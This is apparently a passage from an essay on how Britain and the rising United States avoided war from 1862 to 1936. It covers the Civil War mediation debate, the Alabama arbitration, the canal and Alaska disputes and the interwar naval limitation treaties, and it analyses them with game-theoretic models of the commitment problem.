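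George Cornewall Lewis, the war secretary, led the opposition. He argued that "heated and violent partisans" would decide on any proposal, so it hardly mattered whether outsiders found it reasonable. Even if the two sides accepted a truce, the only peaceful solution he could see was an independent slaveholding South, which Britain would have helped to create. Lord Derby, the leader of the opposition in Parliament, also advised against acting. He said recognition would anger the North without helping the South or bringing Britain a single bale of cotton. It would not help Britain unless the navy also broke the Union blockade, which would be an act of hostility. On 22 October Palmerston told Russell that Britain must "continue merely to be lookers-on" until the war took a more decided turn.

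Napoleon III of France reopened the question by proposing that Britain, France and Russia ask for a six-month truce and a suspension of the blockade. Palmerston doubted that the North would let the South resupply itself. He also saw no terms on runaway slaves that both the South and the English public would accept. Lewis added that "five intervening Powers have first to satisfy one another", since they might disagree over slavery or borders.

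When the cabinet met on 11 and 12 November, Russell argued that refusing France might push it towards Russia. Palmerston supported him half-heartedly, citing the distress in Lancashire, where mills had run short of cotton. Nearly every other minister except Gladstone attacked the plan, mainly because its proposed truce favoured the South so heavily that the North would never accept it. Palmerston gave way, and Britain declined.

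In the letters and memoranda that Adams quotes, no minister argues that Britain should divide the United States to keep it from becoming too strong, although the radical MP John Arthur Roebuck had said in August, at a banquet Palmerston attended, that "a divided America will be a benefit to England". Ministers instead discussed whether an offer would work, whether it would lead to war, and what it would mean for slavery, Lancashire and relations with France.

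Seward had secretly told the American minister in London to refuse any offer of mediation and to suspend his duties if Britain recognised the South. Adams found no proof that the cabinet knew of this order, so it cannot be shown to have deterred them. Schake's explanation is that Palmerston feared Lincoln's government could stir up unrest in Ireland and Scotland, because so many Irish and Scottish people had settled in the industrial North. The letters Adams quotes do not mention this fear either.

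More important, almost everyone in the cabinet thought the Union had already lost the South for good. Even Russell, the keenest advocate of action, wanted to end a war whose result he considered settled. The ministers expected the United States to break up without their help, so they did not knowingly pass up a chance to stop a future superpower. Their decision is therefore weak evidence of how they would have treated a rival they expected to recover.

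### Paying for the *Alabama*

Britain's neutrality in the Civil War left the United States with one serious grievance. A Confederate agent, James Bulloch, ordered ships from British yards under false ownership and armed them at sea. The most destructive was the *Alabama*, which left Liverpool in July 1862 after the American minister had asked the British government to seize it. In 1863 the government detained two more of Bulloch's warships and bought them for the Royal Navy. Campbell points out that Britain had its own reason to stop this trade, because it owned the world's largest merchant fleet and a neutral country might let Britain's enemies buy warships from its yards in a future war.

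After the war the United States demanded payment for the damage, and relations stayed bad. Until the claims were settled, Stacey writes, Washington showed little eagerness to stop the Fenians, Irish-American nationalists who were raiding Canada. In the Treaty of Washington of 1871, Britain expressed regret over the ships, accepted rules on how carefully a neutral must prevent such escapes, and agreed to let an international tribunal judge its past conduct by those rules. The treaty also sent the San Juan dispute to the German Emperor, who decided for the United States in 1872.

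The tribunal met in Geneva, with one arbitrator each from Britain, the United States, Italy, Switzerland and Brazil. In September 1872 it awarded the United States $15.5 million. The award covered only damage done by the warships, as *United Kingdom and the American Civil War* notes, and left out the far larger sums some Americans had demanded for the lengthening of the war. The British arbitrator dissented, but Britain paid. Britain still had the stronger navy and, like the loser of Powell's lottery, could have refused the result. But the award was small compared with the cost of a war, and the precedent protected British shipping.

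Campbell adds that the treaty amounted to American recognition of the Dominion of Canada, which most of the colonies had formed in 1867. The treaty did not mention armaments, yet the border soon became undefended, which people later credited to Rush–Bagot. Britain had kept about 18,000 regular soldiers in North America in 1862. British troops left Quebec in November 1871, and outside the naval stations they did not return. Neither side did important work on the border forts after 1872. In 1873 a British guarantee of a Canadian loan for forts became a guarantee of a loan for a transcontinental railway.

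### How much the settlements explain

Stacey concludes that the two countries disarmed because they no longer had any serious disagreement. This supports the idea that settling borders eased the commitment problem. Once the treaties of 1818, 1842 and 1846 had divided the continent, the remaining disputes concerned ships, an island and money. Governments could settle these without making either side much stronger, so there was less to win by going to war. But the Americans could still try to take Canada at any time, and for 25 years after the Oregon treaty both countries kept building forts in case they did.

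A rival explanation is that Canada served as a hostage. The Americans could seize it if Britain attacked, so Britain risked losing Canada on top of its losses in the fighting. Palmerston's worry about winter shows that ministers took this threat seriously. But it did not decide their conduct, since in the *Trent* affair Britain risked war at the start of winter, when Canada was most exposed. The United States was exposed too, because the Royal Navy could attack its ports, as the pattern of American fort-building shows.

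The hostage explanation fits the end of the Civil War better. By 1865 the Union had clearly survived, and people in Britain and Canada feared that its victorious army would turn north. A declining state that feared the future might have attacked earlier, while the South was still fighting. Britain instead spent a quarter of a million pounds on forts opposite Quebec. Canada's exposure to a huge American army near the border gave Britain a good reason not to start a war.

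Alternatively, few people in London may yet have seen the United States as a rival. The 1862 debate supports this explanation more strongly than the other two. Campbell argues that Britain regarded the United States as a second-tier power and put Europe first. When the cabinet debated mediation, a revolution in Greece had reopened the question of the Ottoman lands, and Britain was competing with France to build ironclad warships. Schake emphasises a sense of likeness between the two societies, but she dates its beginnings to the 1870s.

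The border lasted even though the United States could have demanded more after 1871, when Britain had almost no army in Canada and American power kept growing. A state that took whatever its power allowed would have done so. American indifference cannot explain this restraint, because the United States pressed Britain again over Venezuela in 1895 and over the Alaska boundary a few years later. It pursued both disputes through arbitration and left the main border where the treaties had put it.

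## Britain gives way in the Americas, 1895–1906

In 1895 Britain still held Canada, British Guiana, Jamaica and several smaller colonies in the Americas, and it had treaty rights over any canal across Central America. The United States had already overtaken Britain in industry, though not at sea. Over the next eleven years Britain accepted American demands about a border in South America, the canal and the boundary of Alaska. It then withdrew most of its warships from the region and the last of its soldiers from Canada.

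### The balance around 1900

The following figures come from Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), a history of how economic strength has supported military power.

| Measure | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing, 1880 | 22.9% | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| Share of world manufacturing, 1900 | 18.5% | 23.6% | 13.2% |
| Pig iron, 1890 (million tons) | 8.0 | 9.3 | 4.1 |
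| Steel, 1900 (million tons) | 5.0 | 10.3 | 6.3 |
| Warship tonnage, 1890 | 679,000 | 240,000 | 190,000 |
| Warship tonnage, 1900 | 1,065,000 | 333,000 | 285,000 |

In 1900 the United States made twice as much steel as Britain, but its navy was less than a third the size of Britain's, and the naval gap had widened during the 1890s. Britain would have been the favourite in an all-out naval war between the two.

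Britain could not send its whole navy, however. In 1889 it had adopted the two-power standard, which required its navy to match the next two strongest combined. Those belonged to France and Russia, which became allies in 1894. By Kennedy's figures, the two had 882,000 tons between them in 1900. If Britain had kept that much back to match them, it would have had about 183,000 tons left, a little over half the American total. Tonnage is a crude measure, but it shows why a country with the world's largest navy could feel weak in the western Atlantic.

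The American rise was large but gradual. The American share of world manufacturing grew by about nine points in twenty years, or less than half a point a year. By Powell's reasoning, a shift this slow gave Britain little cause to attack.

British leaders did notice the change. In March 1902 Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, wrote to Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, that America was bound to forge ahead. He thought that intervening in the American Civil War might have reduced the United States to "manageable proportions", and that Britain would not get such a chance again. No minister made this argument in the 1862 cabinet papers discussed above. Salisbury reasoned like the declining state in the theory, but he believed the time to act had passed.

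### Arbitration over Venezuela

Britain and Venezuela had long disputed the border of British Guiana. On 20 July 1895 Richard Olney, the American secretary of state, demanded arbitration under the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy since 1823 of opposing new European control in the Americas. He declared that the United States was "practically sovereign on this continent" and called any permanent union between a European and an American state unnatural. Accepting this principle would have undermined Britain's title to Canada.

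According to Adams (2002) in *Our Brothers Across the Ocean?*, Salisbury dismissed the note and did not reply until December. On 17 December President Cleveland sent Congress a message that indirectly threatened war if Britain refused American demands. Salisbury then accepted arbitration. In October 1899 a tribunal in Paris awarded most of the disputed land to British Guiana.

Britain therefore lost little territory, but it conceded the right of the United States to involve itself in a British dispute with a third country in the Americas. This set an awkward precedent for Britain's other colonies there, though it gave the United States no new ships, bases or territory with which to press its next demand.

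The crisis made British ministers think seriously about fighting the United States. In January 1896 Salisbury told his chancellor of the exchequer that war with the United States in the not distant future was "something more than a possibility", and that naval spending should take account of it. Later that month Arthur Balfour, his nephew and a leading minister, said in a speech that such a war would carry "some of the unnatural horror of a civil war". Salisbury was planning for a war that Balfour was trying to make unthinkable, but neither proposed to start one before the United States grew stronger.

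### The canal treaties

The next dispute was over a canal across Central America, which would make the United States stronger. In the Clayton–Bulwer Treaty of 1850, Britain and the United States had agreed to cooperate in building any such canal. Neither would fortify it or dominate the surrounding region, and ships of both countries could use it even if the two were at war. The treaty was a bargain over power because it limited the military value of a canal that did not yet exist.

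In 1898 the United States went to war with Spain, and the battleship *Oregon* took two months to sail from San Francisco round South America to the Caribbean. Americans now wanted a canal of their own so that the navy could move between the two coasts. In February 1900 John Hay, the secretary of state, and Sir Julian Pauncefote, the British ambassador, signed a treaty that let the United States build and run the canal alone. It also required the canal to stay open to all nations' merchant ships and warships on equal terms, in war and peace.

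Salisbury told Queen Victoria that the treaty did not injure "the essential interests of Great Britain". He also warned her that if Britain had refused, the Americans might have abandoned the 1850 treaty. But many Americans thought Hay had conceded too much, and in December 1900 the Senate amended the new treaty before approving it. Under its changes, the neutrality rules would no longer apply to measures the United States took with its own forces for its own defence. The senators also declared the 1850 treaty void and removed an article inviting other countries to join the new one.

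Lord Lansdowne, the new foreign secretary, warned the cabinet that if Britain rejected the changes, Congress would probably pass a bill that ignored the old treaty. The cabinet rejected them anyway, but decided to do nothing more unless the Americans infringed the treaty. The Board of Trade expected a canal to help British commerce, but the Admiralty told Lansdowne that building one was "not really in the interests of Great Britain", because it would strengthen the American navy.

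Lansdowne objected mainly to the way the Senate had made its changes to the treaty. He told Pauncefote that they had been "thrown down upon the floor" and that Britain was expected to pick them up and swallow them. His one objection of substance was that, without the article inviting other countries to join, only Britain and the United States would have had a treaty duty to respect the canal's neutrality.

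Hay sent a new draft in the spring of 1901, and by July Lansdowne was ready to concede most of what he had refused in February. He told the cabinet that the rule against forts had been "of no practical value to us". He thought that the Americans were unlikely to spend money on forts, and that forts would not decide who controlled the canal in a war. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge assured him that the United States would now take sole responsibility for keeping the canal neutral, which largely met his other objection.

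The final treaty, signed in November 1901, kept the promise of equal access but dropped the ban on forts. Hay wrote that he had "got everything I asked for". Lansdowne was wrong about the money, because the United States later fortified both entrances to the canal.

### Concessions that make the other side stronger

Because a rising state cannot promise to forgo an advantage, its rival might seem better off fighting than giving up even a small source of power, since one concession would lead to another.

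Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) showed that this reasoning is mostly wrong. In his model, two states repeatedly divide a territory, and the territory each holds today determines its chance of winning a war tomorrow. In each period, one state announces a division, and the other can accept it or go to war to reverse it. If the odds change smoothly with territory, war never occurs. The announcing state demands as much as the other will give up without fighting, then makes another small demand in the next period. Fearon calls this gradual appeasement, or "salami tactics".

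His condition for accepting a demand can be rearranged to show why it works. Let p be the demanding state's chance of winning before the concession and p′ its chance afterwards, and let x be the share of the territory it will then hold. Let c be what a war would cost the conceding state, measured in periods' worth of the whole territory, and let δ be the discount factor as before. If the states are neutral about risk, the conceding state accepts as long as

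p′ − p ≤ (1 − δ)(p′ − x) + (1 − δ)²c.

The left side is the military strength a state loses by conceding. The right side is the value of one more period of peace, during which the state keeps a larger share than its new odds of winning a war would justify and puts off the losses that war would bring.

Suppose that δ is 0.95, that the concession brings the demanding state's chance of winning to 60 percent and its share to 40 percent, and that the losses from war equal two periods. The right side is then 0.01 + 0.005, so the conceding state will accept a concession that raises the other's chance of winning by up to 1.5 percentage points. If δ is 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.2 points. More patient states make smaller concessions, but they still concede rather than fight.

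In this model, the concessions tend to stop at a rough balance if each piece of territory adds little to a state's strength. If each piece adds a lot, the weaker state may give way until it has almost nothing left, so peace can be a very bad outcome for it.

War becomes possible when a concession changes the military odds all at once. Fearon's example is land across a mountain range or river, where a first foothold could bring a sudden military advantage. A state facing such a demand cannot concede a little at a time, and it knows that its rival will exploit the full advantage afterwards. In Fearon's model, a sudden shift of any size can cause war if the states are patient enough and the demanding state would rather fight than accept the existing division.

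If this were generally true, peace would be very fragile, since rivers and ridges are common. Powell found that the result depends on Fearon's assumption that the cost of war is a one-time loss. If war instead destroys a share d of all future benefits, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain between patient states, which is the same threshold as for a shift caused by economic growth.

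The threshold holds only when the conceding state can set the terms. That state then keeps everything saved by avoiding war, which helps make up for its worse odds later. If the demanding state sets the terms, it takes all of those savings and leaves the other no better off than if it had fought. Powell found that in this case even a small jump in power can lead to war, however destructive the war would be.

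### Whether the canal was a jump in power

Conceding a canal can cause a jump in the other side's power. An unfinished canal carries no ships, so the American navy would gain nothing during construction and the whole advantage on the day the canal opened. Britain could not concede it in small steps, as states do in Fearon's peaceful case.

The change in the odds was probably still well below Powell's threshold. The canal would let the United States bring its Atlantic and Pacific squadrons together in weeks instead of months, which mattered a great deal in the Caribbean but less in the places that would decide a larger war. The American army could already threaten Canada by land, and the canal did not bring American ships closer to Britain or help them much against a Royal Navy three times their size. It seems unlikely to have raised the American chance of winning by even 11 points, the threshold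 if war would destroy only a tenth of the benefits.

By Powell's reasoning, even a modest jump in American power could have been dangerous if the Americans were setting the terms, and over the canal they mostly were. In the summer of 1901, Lansdowne suggested several changes to bring the treaty closer to the rules for the Suez Canal. Hay answered that it was useless to discuss anything the Senate would reject, and Lansdowne dropped the changes.

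War did not become likely, partly because the demanding state in Fearon's model must also be willing to fight. There is little sign that the United States would have gone to war to get Britain's signature. It didn't need to, because Congress could have ignored the 1850 treaty and started digging the canal. In Fearon's terms this would have been a fait accompli, which Britain could accept or go to war to reverse. Refusing to sign would not have kept the United States weaker unless Britain was also ready to attack. The cabinet's decision to wait until the Americans broke the old treaty suggests that Britain was not.

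Time also helped, because the canal did not open until August 1914, almost thirteen years after the treaty. That gave Britain years to move its forces and settle other quarrels. In the model, a long delay does not remove the problem, since a declining state could wait and attack just before the opening. But when the canal opened, Britain had been at war with Germany for eleven days and badly wanted American goodwill.

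### Alaska and the empty naval stations

The gold rush in the Klondike, in north-western Canada, made the long-neglected boundary of southern Alaska important. The most valuable land lay at the heads of the inlets through which miners and supplies reached the interior. In 1899 the dispute broke up a commission trying to settle all the quarrels between Canada and the United States. Canada wanted Britain to negotiate on the canal only if the boundary was negotiated at the same time. The cabinet refused, and so gave up its best chance of getting something specific in return for the canal.

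In 1903 Britain and the United States sent the Alaska boundary dispute to a tribunal with three members from each side and no neutral member. President Theodore Roosevelt, who had already sent troops to the area, chose Secretary of War Elihu Root, Senator Henry Cabot Lodge and a former senator from the Pacific coast. Britain chose two Canadians and the Lord Chief Justice of England, Lord Alverstone. In October Alverstone voted with the Americans on the main questions, and the Canadians refused to sign the award.

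Unlike the Geneva arbitration of 1872, the Alaska tribunal had no neutral members with the deciding votes. The Americans could hardly lose, but the tribunal let Britain yield through a judge's decision rather than under an open threat, and the loss fell on Canada. Adams judges that Lansdowne was ready to concede interests in the Americas that he did not consider vital whenever serious tension arose, and cites Alaska and the canal as the clearest cases.

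Meanwhile the Admiralty had begun to leave the United States out of its calculations. In December 1900 Selborne told the chancellor that Britain's navy must at least equal those of France and Russia combined, "waving out of account altogether" the growing navies of Germany, Japan and the United States. The following year the Admiralty effectively gave up worldwide control of the sea to concentrate in European waters, according to Parham (2023), *To Escape the Thucydides Trap, Washington Must Prioritize*, a policy paper urging American restraint towards China. The Admiralty assumed that Japan and the United States would support British interests, or at least not challenge them.

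From late 1904 Sir John Fisher, the new professional head of the navy, redistributed its ships based on this assumption. He brought warships home from the American stations and scaled back the dockyards at Halifax, on Canada's Atlantic coast, and Esquimalt, on the Pacific. By the end of 1906 the British garrisons at both ports had left.

The withdrawal was harder to reverse than a treaty. Americans had long seen British bases as places from which Britain could attack them, and Britain could no longer do that quickly. But Britain also lost the means to defend Canada. If the United States had decided to take it, Britain could have done little except threaten American trade and ports from across the ocean.

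### What Britain got in return

Britain gained mainly by being able to use its ships and soldiers elsewhere. It also gained American neutrality when it most needed it, during the war with the Boer republics in South Africa that began in October 1899. Much of Europe was hostile to Britain, and many Americans sympathised with the Boers too. President McKinley received the Boer envoys politely but refused to press for mediation. Foreign mediation had been a danger for the Union in 1862, during the Civil War. Britain had earned some of this goodwill by letting the Americans use its ports and its telegraph cable at Hong Kong during their war with Spain.

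These favours did not depend on any American promise of future restraint. The two governments tried to make such a promise in 1897, when Olney and Pauncefote negotiated a general treaty to arbitrate disputes between their countries, but the Senate rejected it. After that and the canal vote, British ministers knew that an American secretary of state could not guarantee the Senate's approval of his treaties.

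The United States had a mixed record of keeping the canal treaty's promise of equal treatment. In 1912, before the canal opened, Congress exempted American coastal shipping from tolls, and Britain protested that this broke the treaty. President Woodrow Wilson persuaded Congress to repeal the exemption in 1914. The promise had some force, since Wilson thought it worth a political fight at home, but this dispute was about shipping fees. The militarily important promise, to let every nation's warships pass even in wartime, would hardly have bound the United States in a war against Britain.

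The partnership that some British politicians hoped for did not appear either. They wanted the United States to protect British interests in the Americas and help keep China open to trade. The two countries never agreed on a joint policy in East Asia and disagreed over the war between Russia and Japan in 1904–05. Adams also finds that diplomacy after the Alaska verdict settled little. Giving way had therefore let Britain avoid a quarrel, an outcome it valued highly, but had not gained it an ally.

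### Germany, Japan and vital interests

Fear of fighting several powers at once was a stronger motive for Britain's retreat than fear of Germany alone. The growth of German naval power, the most familiar explanation, fits the withdrawal of ships after 1904 better than the earlier concessions. Germany alarmed Britain during the Venezuelan crisis, when the Kaiser congratulated the Boer leader Paul Kruger on defeating a British-led raid. But its great naval expansion began only in 1898, and in 1900 Selborne was still building ships against France and Russia. Lansdowne wrote in his first days at the Foreign Office that he hoped to strengthen relations with Germany. In the winter of 1902–03 Britain even joined Germany in blockading Venezuela to collect debts, which somewhat damaged its standing in the United States.

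The alliance with Japan, signed in January 1902, was part of the same effort to reduce the number of possible enemies, though it came too late to explain the canal treaty. Together with the 1904 agreement with France, it eased the pressure on the navy in distant waters and made it safer for Fisher to bring ships home. With fewer threats elsewhere, Britain could more easily accept a weak position in the Americas.

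Lynch and Hoffman (2020), in *Past Eras of Great Power Competition*, compared four rivalries between leading and rising powers and found that only the British–American one ended without war. They conclude that skilful statesmanship can prevent such wars. Lansdowne's conduct over the canal supports the narrower claim that his diplomacy affected the tone of the settlement, since the cabinet had decided before he took office to let the Americans build the canal. In October 1901 he accepted much of what he had rejected in February, because Hay had asked politely.

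Parham explains this more simply: Britain could give way because the United States never threatened its vital interests. Britain needed to control the seas around Europe and keep its route to India open. The Americas mattered, but not enough to fight over. The evidence supports much of this. Salisbury and Lansdowne both separated essential interests from the rest in almost these words, and the navy moved its ships accordingly. If Parham is right, Britain had no commitment problem to solve, because even a much stronger United States would demand nothing that Britain could not bear to lose.

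The argument has two weaknesses. First, it is easy to call an interest vital after seeing that a state fought for it, so the label needs evidence from before the decision. The ministers' letters provide some here. Second, and more seriously, a list of vital interests covers what a rival demands now, but a commitment problem concerns what it could demand later. Britain imported much of its food across the Atlantic, so an American fleet strong enough to control that ocean could have threatened Britain's survival without an invasion.

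British ministers were therefore relying on a belief about American aims, and they had some grounds for it. By 1900 Jamaica sold 64 percent of its exports to the United States, which suggests that Americans could get much of what they wanted from British colonies without annexing them. The American government also left Canada alone after the garrisons went home, although Fearon's model would predict further demands. But the hardest test of the belief came only in 1916, when the United States set out to build a navy equal to Britain's.

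## Naval arms limitation between Britain, the United States and Japan, 1921–1936

In 1916 Congress voted for a shipbuilding programme that would give the United States a navy "second to none". The prospect of an American fleet as large as Britain's cast doubt on the British belief that the United States would demand nothing vital to Britain. The United States could afford such a fleet, and by 1913 it made four times as much steel as Britain (Hall 1982, *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*). After the First World War the Royal Navy still equalled all other navies combined (Schake 2017, *A Tale of Two Hegemons*), but Britain could not match its rivals' spending.

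### Officials who thought war possible

The worst quarrel between Britain and the United States concerned trade in wartime. Britain relied on blockade, which meant stopping neutral ships, while the United States insisted that neutrals could trade freely. Michael Hall (1990), in *Anglo-American Relations and Naval Policy, 1919-1930*, judges that between 1914 and 1917 this dispute came dangerously close to drawing the United States into war against Britain. An American navy of equal strength could have broken a British blockade, or imposed one on Britain itself.

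Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, quotes an American adviser and a British official as evidence that the rivalry between their countries was serious. In July 1919 Edward House, an adviser to President Wilson, warned him that relations with Britain were starting to resemble those between England and Germany before 1914. In September 1927 Robert Vansittart, head of the Foreign Office's American department, wrote that war with America would be "the most futile and damnable of all" but was not unthinkable.

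Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, wrote in 1927 that it was right to go on calling war between Britain and the United States unthinkable, though "everyone knows that this is not true". Historyasm's *Anglo American War of 1928* (2012), an unsigned blog post, quotes him and describes, without giving sources, a lunch in July 1927 between Sir Esme Howard, the British ambassador, and Herbert Hoover, the secretary of commerce. They met to plan how to convince the public that such a war was absurd, but ended up discussing how each side would fight it. Hoover expected Canada to stay neutral. American planners later assumed that their army would invade Canada, and the Royal Navy intended to send a battle fleet across the Atlantic.

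Armed forces plan for many wars that nobody expects, so the plans are weak evidence. Vansittart's note is better evidence because he wrote it for colleagues. He argued that Britain would be more likely to avoid the war if officials stopped calling it unthinkable. None of these men wanted to fight, but they did not think good relations made war impossible.

### The Washington treaty

The United States invited the naval powers to a conference in Washington, which opened in November 1921. On 6 February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty limiting their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives figures for the three largest navies.

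| | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships kept at first | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| Their tonnage | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 |
| Permanent limit on capital ships (tons) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Limit on aircraft carriers (tons) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |

France and Italy could each have 175,000 tons of capital ships. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches.

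The three largest navies had to scrap every capital ship, built or unfinished, that the treaty did not allow them to keep. By Chadefaux's count, the United States gave up 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Within six months, the owner had to remove each ship's guns, ammunition and instruments, and either its side armour or its engines. Within eighteen months, it had to sink the ship, break it up or use it only as a target. With a few listed exceptions, including two new British ships, no signatory could start building a capital ship until November 1931.

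Britain, Japan and the United States also promised not to build or improve bases on many of their Pacific islands. The ban covered the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Formosa (now Taiwan), but not Hawaii, Australia or Singapore. This left the American fleet without a strong base near Japan, so Japan's 315,000 tons counted for more in its own waters than the ratio suggests.

At the same conference Britain gave up its 1902 alliance with Japan. A treaty among Britain, the United States, France and Japan replaced it, according to History Is Now Magazine's *The US and Great Britain* (2021). The draft that Senator Lodge made public in December 1921, printed in Directory and Chronicle's *Washington Conference Resolutions, 1921* (1922), concerned the four powers' rights in their Pacific islands. Unlike the alliance, the draft did not oblige any of them to fight for another.

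Britain accepted naval equality with the United States because it expected to lose a building race. British delegates argued that an empire spread across three oceans needed a larger navy, but the Americans refused. Schake writes that the United States forced Britain to end the Japanese alliance, and she quotes the view that the Washington Conference succeeded because the United States threatened to bankrupt Britain in an arms race. She notes that public support for the American warship-building programme of 1916 was fading, and that President Harding traded it away. Britain may therefore have made concessions to stop ships that Congress would not have funded in full.

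Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw an advantage in the treaty. He reasoned that accepting limits on Japan's fleet would reduce the American fleet that threatened it, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* reports that when the talks began, Japan had 55 percent as many capital ships as the United States but only 18 percent of the American GDP. The treaty let Japan keep 60 percent of the American tonnage, far more than it could have hoped for in an unlimited arms race.

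### Trading ships instead of promises

Chadefaux uses the Washington treaty to illustrate a general solution to the commitment problem. In most models of war, states can bargain over territory, but their military strength changes by itself. He asks what happens if they can bargain over strength too. Fearon had suggested that a rising state might give up part of its rise, and Chadefaux set out to prove when this would work.

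His first model leaves this possibility out. In each of two rounds, the rising state offers a division of a territory worth 1 per round, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole territory until the end, and each side pays a one-time cost. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rising state's chances of winning in the two rounds, c the declining state's cost of war and δ its discount factor. Peace is impossible if

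p₂ > p₁(1 + δ)/δ + c(1 − δ)/δ.

Suppose that p₁ is 0.3, c is 0.2 and δ is 0.9. The right side is then about 0.66, so a jump to 0.7 means war. If the declining state fights at once, it can expect (1 − 0.3) × 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.13. The best peace it can get is the whole territory in the first round and a tenth of it in the second, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09.

In his second model the two states also divide a stock of military resources, and each side's share determines its chance of winning in the next round. The rising state can now hand over enough ships to lower p₂, its chance of winning in the second round, to 0.6. It can then offer the declining state 95 percent of the territory in the first round and 20 percent in the second, which is worth 1.13 to the declining state, the same as a war. If the two states have the same costs and patience, the rising state gets 0.77 from this deal,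 compared with 0.37 from fighting.

Chadefaux proves that war never happens in this second model, however large or sudden the shift in power would have been. The declining state need not trust a promise about the second round, because the rising state no longer has the ships to demand more. He concludes that a shift in power between two states is never enough to explain a war, and that an explanation of war must also show why they could not trade the sources of power.

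He adds that such trades are easy to overlook because states often limit themselves without a treaty. In the eighteenth century, the French foreign minister Choiseul kept France's fleet at two-thirds the size of Britain's so that Britain would not feel threatened and attack.

### Why battleships were easy to count

Capital ships closely resembled the resource in Chadefaux's model. They added nothing to a country's wealth, and owners could destroy them beyond repair. Negotiators could also adjust the balance ship by ship, because a 30,000-ton battleship was only about 6 percent of the British or American limit.

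The treaty required each government to tell the others which ships it meant to replace, when it had authorised their replacements, when it laid each keel and when it finished each ship, along with the ship's tonnage and dimensions. There were no inspectors, but the other governments could check much of this themselves, because only a few yards could build a 35,000-ton ship and the work was hard to hide. The treaty also defined tonnage as the weight of a fully manned and armed ship without its fuel.

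Construction was also slow. A navy could replace a capital ship after twenty years and start building its successor three years earlier. A government that cheated would therefore have waited about three years for its first extra ship, while its rivals could start building as soon as they found out. A government that wanted to leave openly had to give two years' notice. The Rush–Bagot limits on the Great Lakes had also relied on ships that each side could see. Limits on AI would lack this advantage, since people can copy software in secret.

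The treaty did not limit steel mills or shipyards, so the United States could still outbuild Britain whenever it chose. Scrapping ships made a sudden shift in power less likely but did not end the long-term shift.

### The cruiser dispute

The Washington treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and their guns to 8 inches, but it did not limit how many each navy could build. Cruisers were smaller and faster than battleships, and navies used them to protect or hunt merchant ships. They would also enforce or break a blockade, so the old quarrel over trade returned.

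President Coolidge invited the naval powers to a conference in Geneva, which ran from 20 June to 4 August 1927 (Szudarek 2014, *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)*). The U.S. Naval Institute's *From 1 June to 1 July* (1927) reported during the talks that the Americans wanted to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The British wanted many small cruisers to protect the empire's shipping and a strict limit on large ones.

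The two sides agreed on equality but not on how to measure it. Churchill argued to the Cabinet that equal tonnage would leave Britain weaker, according to a later account by Lord Cecil, a British delegate, summarised in The Spectator (1927). Britain would have to use most of its tonnage on small ships that could not threaten America, while America would use most of its tonnage on large cruisers built to fight. Two weeks before that summary, The Spectator had argued that the Cabinet was wrong to let the conference fail over this, since everyone admitted that the United States could outbuild Britain at any time.

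Churchill's objection shows a weakness in arms limits that the battleship treaty had largely avoided. Battleships did roughly the same job in every navy, so total tonnage was a fair measure of strength. But cruisers did different jobs for different countries, so equal tonnage gave them different chances in a war.

Christopher Hall calls 1927 the low point of Anglo-American relations. The next year Britain and France agreed on a compromise that would have limited large cruisers but not small ones, and the Americans rejected it. *The Crisis in Anglo-American Relations, August–November 1928* (2009) quotes the Foreign Office official Robert Craigie, who wrote in November 1928 that any American government was liable to let "temporary animosity or disappointment" cloud its judgement. Craigie thought good relations served American interests, but he worried about commitment because he did not trust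 a future administration to see this.

The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 settled the dispute by setting separate limits for large and small cruisers, so that Britain and the United States each got more of the kind it wanted. The United States could have 18 cruisers with 8-inch guns, compared with 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Britain could have 192,200 tons of cruisers with smaller guns, compared with 143,500 for the United States. The treaty also extended the ban on starting capital ships to the end of 1936, as the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows.

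According to Christopher Hall, the treaties did not stop naval rivalry, but they let Britain give up its supremacy under the guise of granting equality, with little friction or even awareness of the change. They spared Britain a public defeat in a building race. This mattered because ministers can more easily accept a gradual loss that they can describe as a fair agreement.

### When trading power fails

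Chadefaux also says his solution sometimes fails because states cannot hand over some kinds of strength, such as resolve, training, morale or knowledge. He thinks this is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because these qualities mostly multiply the effect of material forces. A country that cannot give up its sailors' skill can still give up enough ships to compensate. This would not work if knowledge alone were enough to win.

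Some kinds of strength, such as a country's first nuclear weapon, can only be gained or given up in large steps. A rising state may then have to choose between a concession too small to satisfy its rival and one so large that the rising state itself has reason to fear its rival.

The problem is harder when the source of power is also a source of wealth. A state loses little by scrapping a battleship, but giving up territory or industry would make its people poorer. Chadefaux writes that China might not be willing to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. The European Coal and Steel Community later tried to address this by supervising the industries without stopping their growth.

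When wealth and power are the same thing, war can occur because one state is more patient than the other. Fearon found that states would avoid war by making small concessions, as long as the military odds changed smoothly. Chadefaux shows that this depends on both states valuing the future equally.

Suppose the declining state makes the offers and would win a war today with a probability of 0.6. The whole territory is worth 1 in each round, fighting costs each side 0.1, and the declining state's chance of winning in the second round is the fourth power of the share it holds in the first. If both states value the two rounds equally, they can agree that the declining state will hold almost 80 percent now, which leaves it with a 40 percent chance of winning later. If the rising state instead cares only about the present, it will let the declining state hold no more than 70 percent. The declining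 state's chance of winning later would then fall to 24 percent, and it would fight because peace would be worth 1.04 to it over both rounds, compared with 1.1 for war.

Chadefaux suggests that a rising democracy and a declining autocracy would be the most dangerous pair, because elected leaders are probably less patient. He admits that nobody can measure patience well enough to test this.

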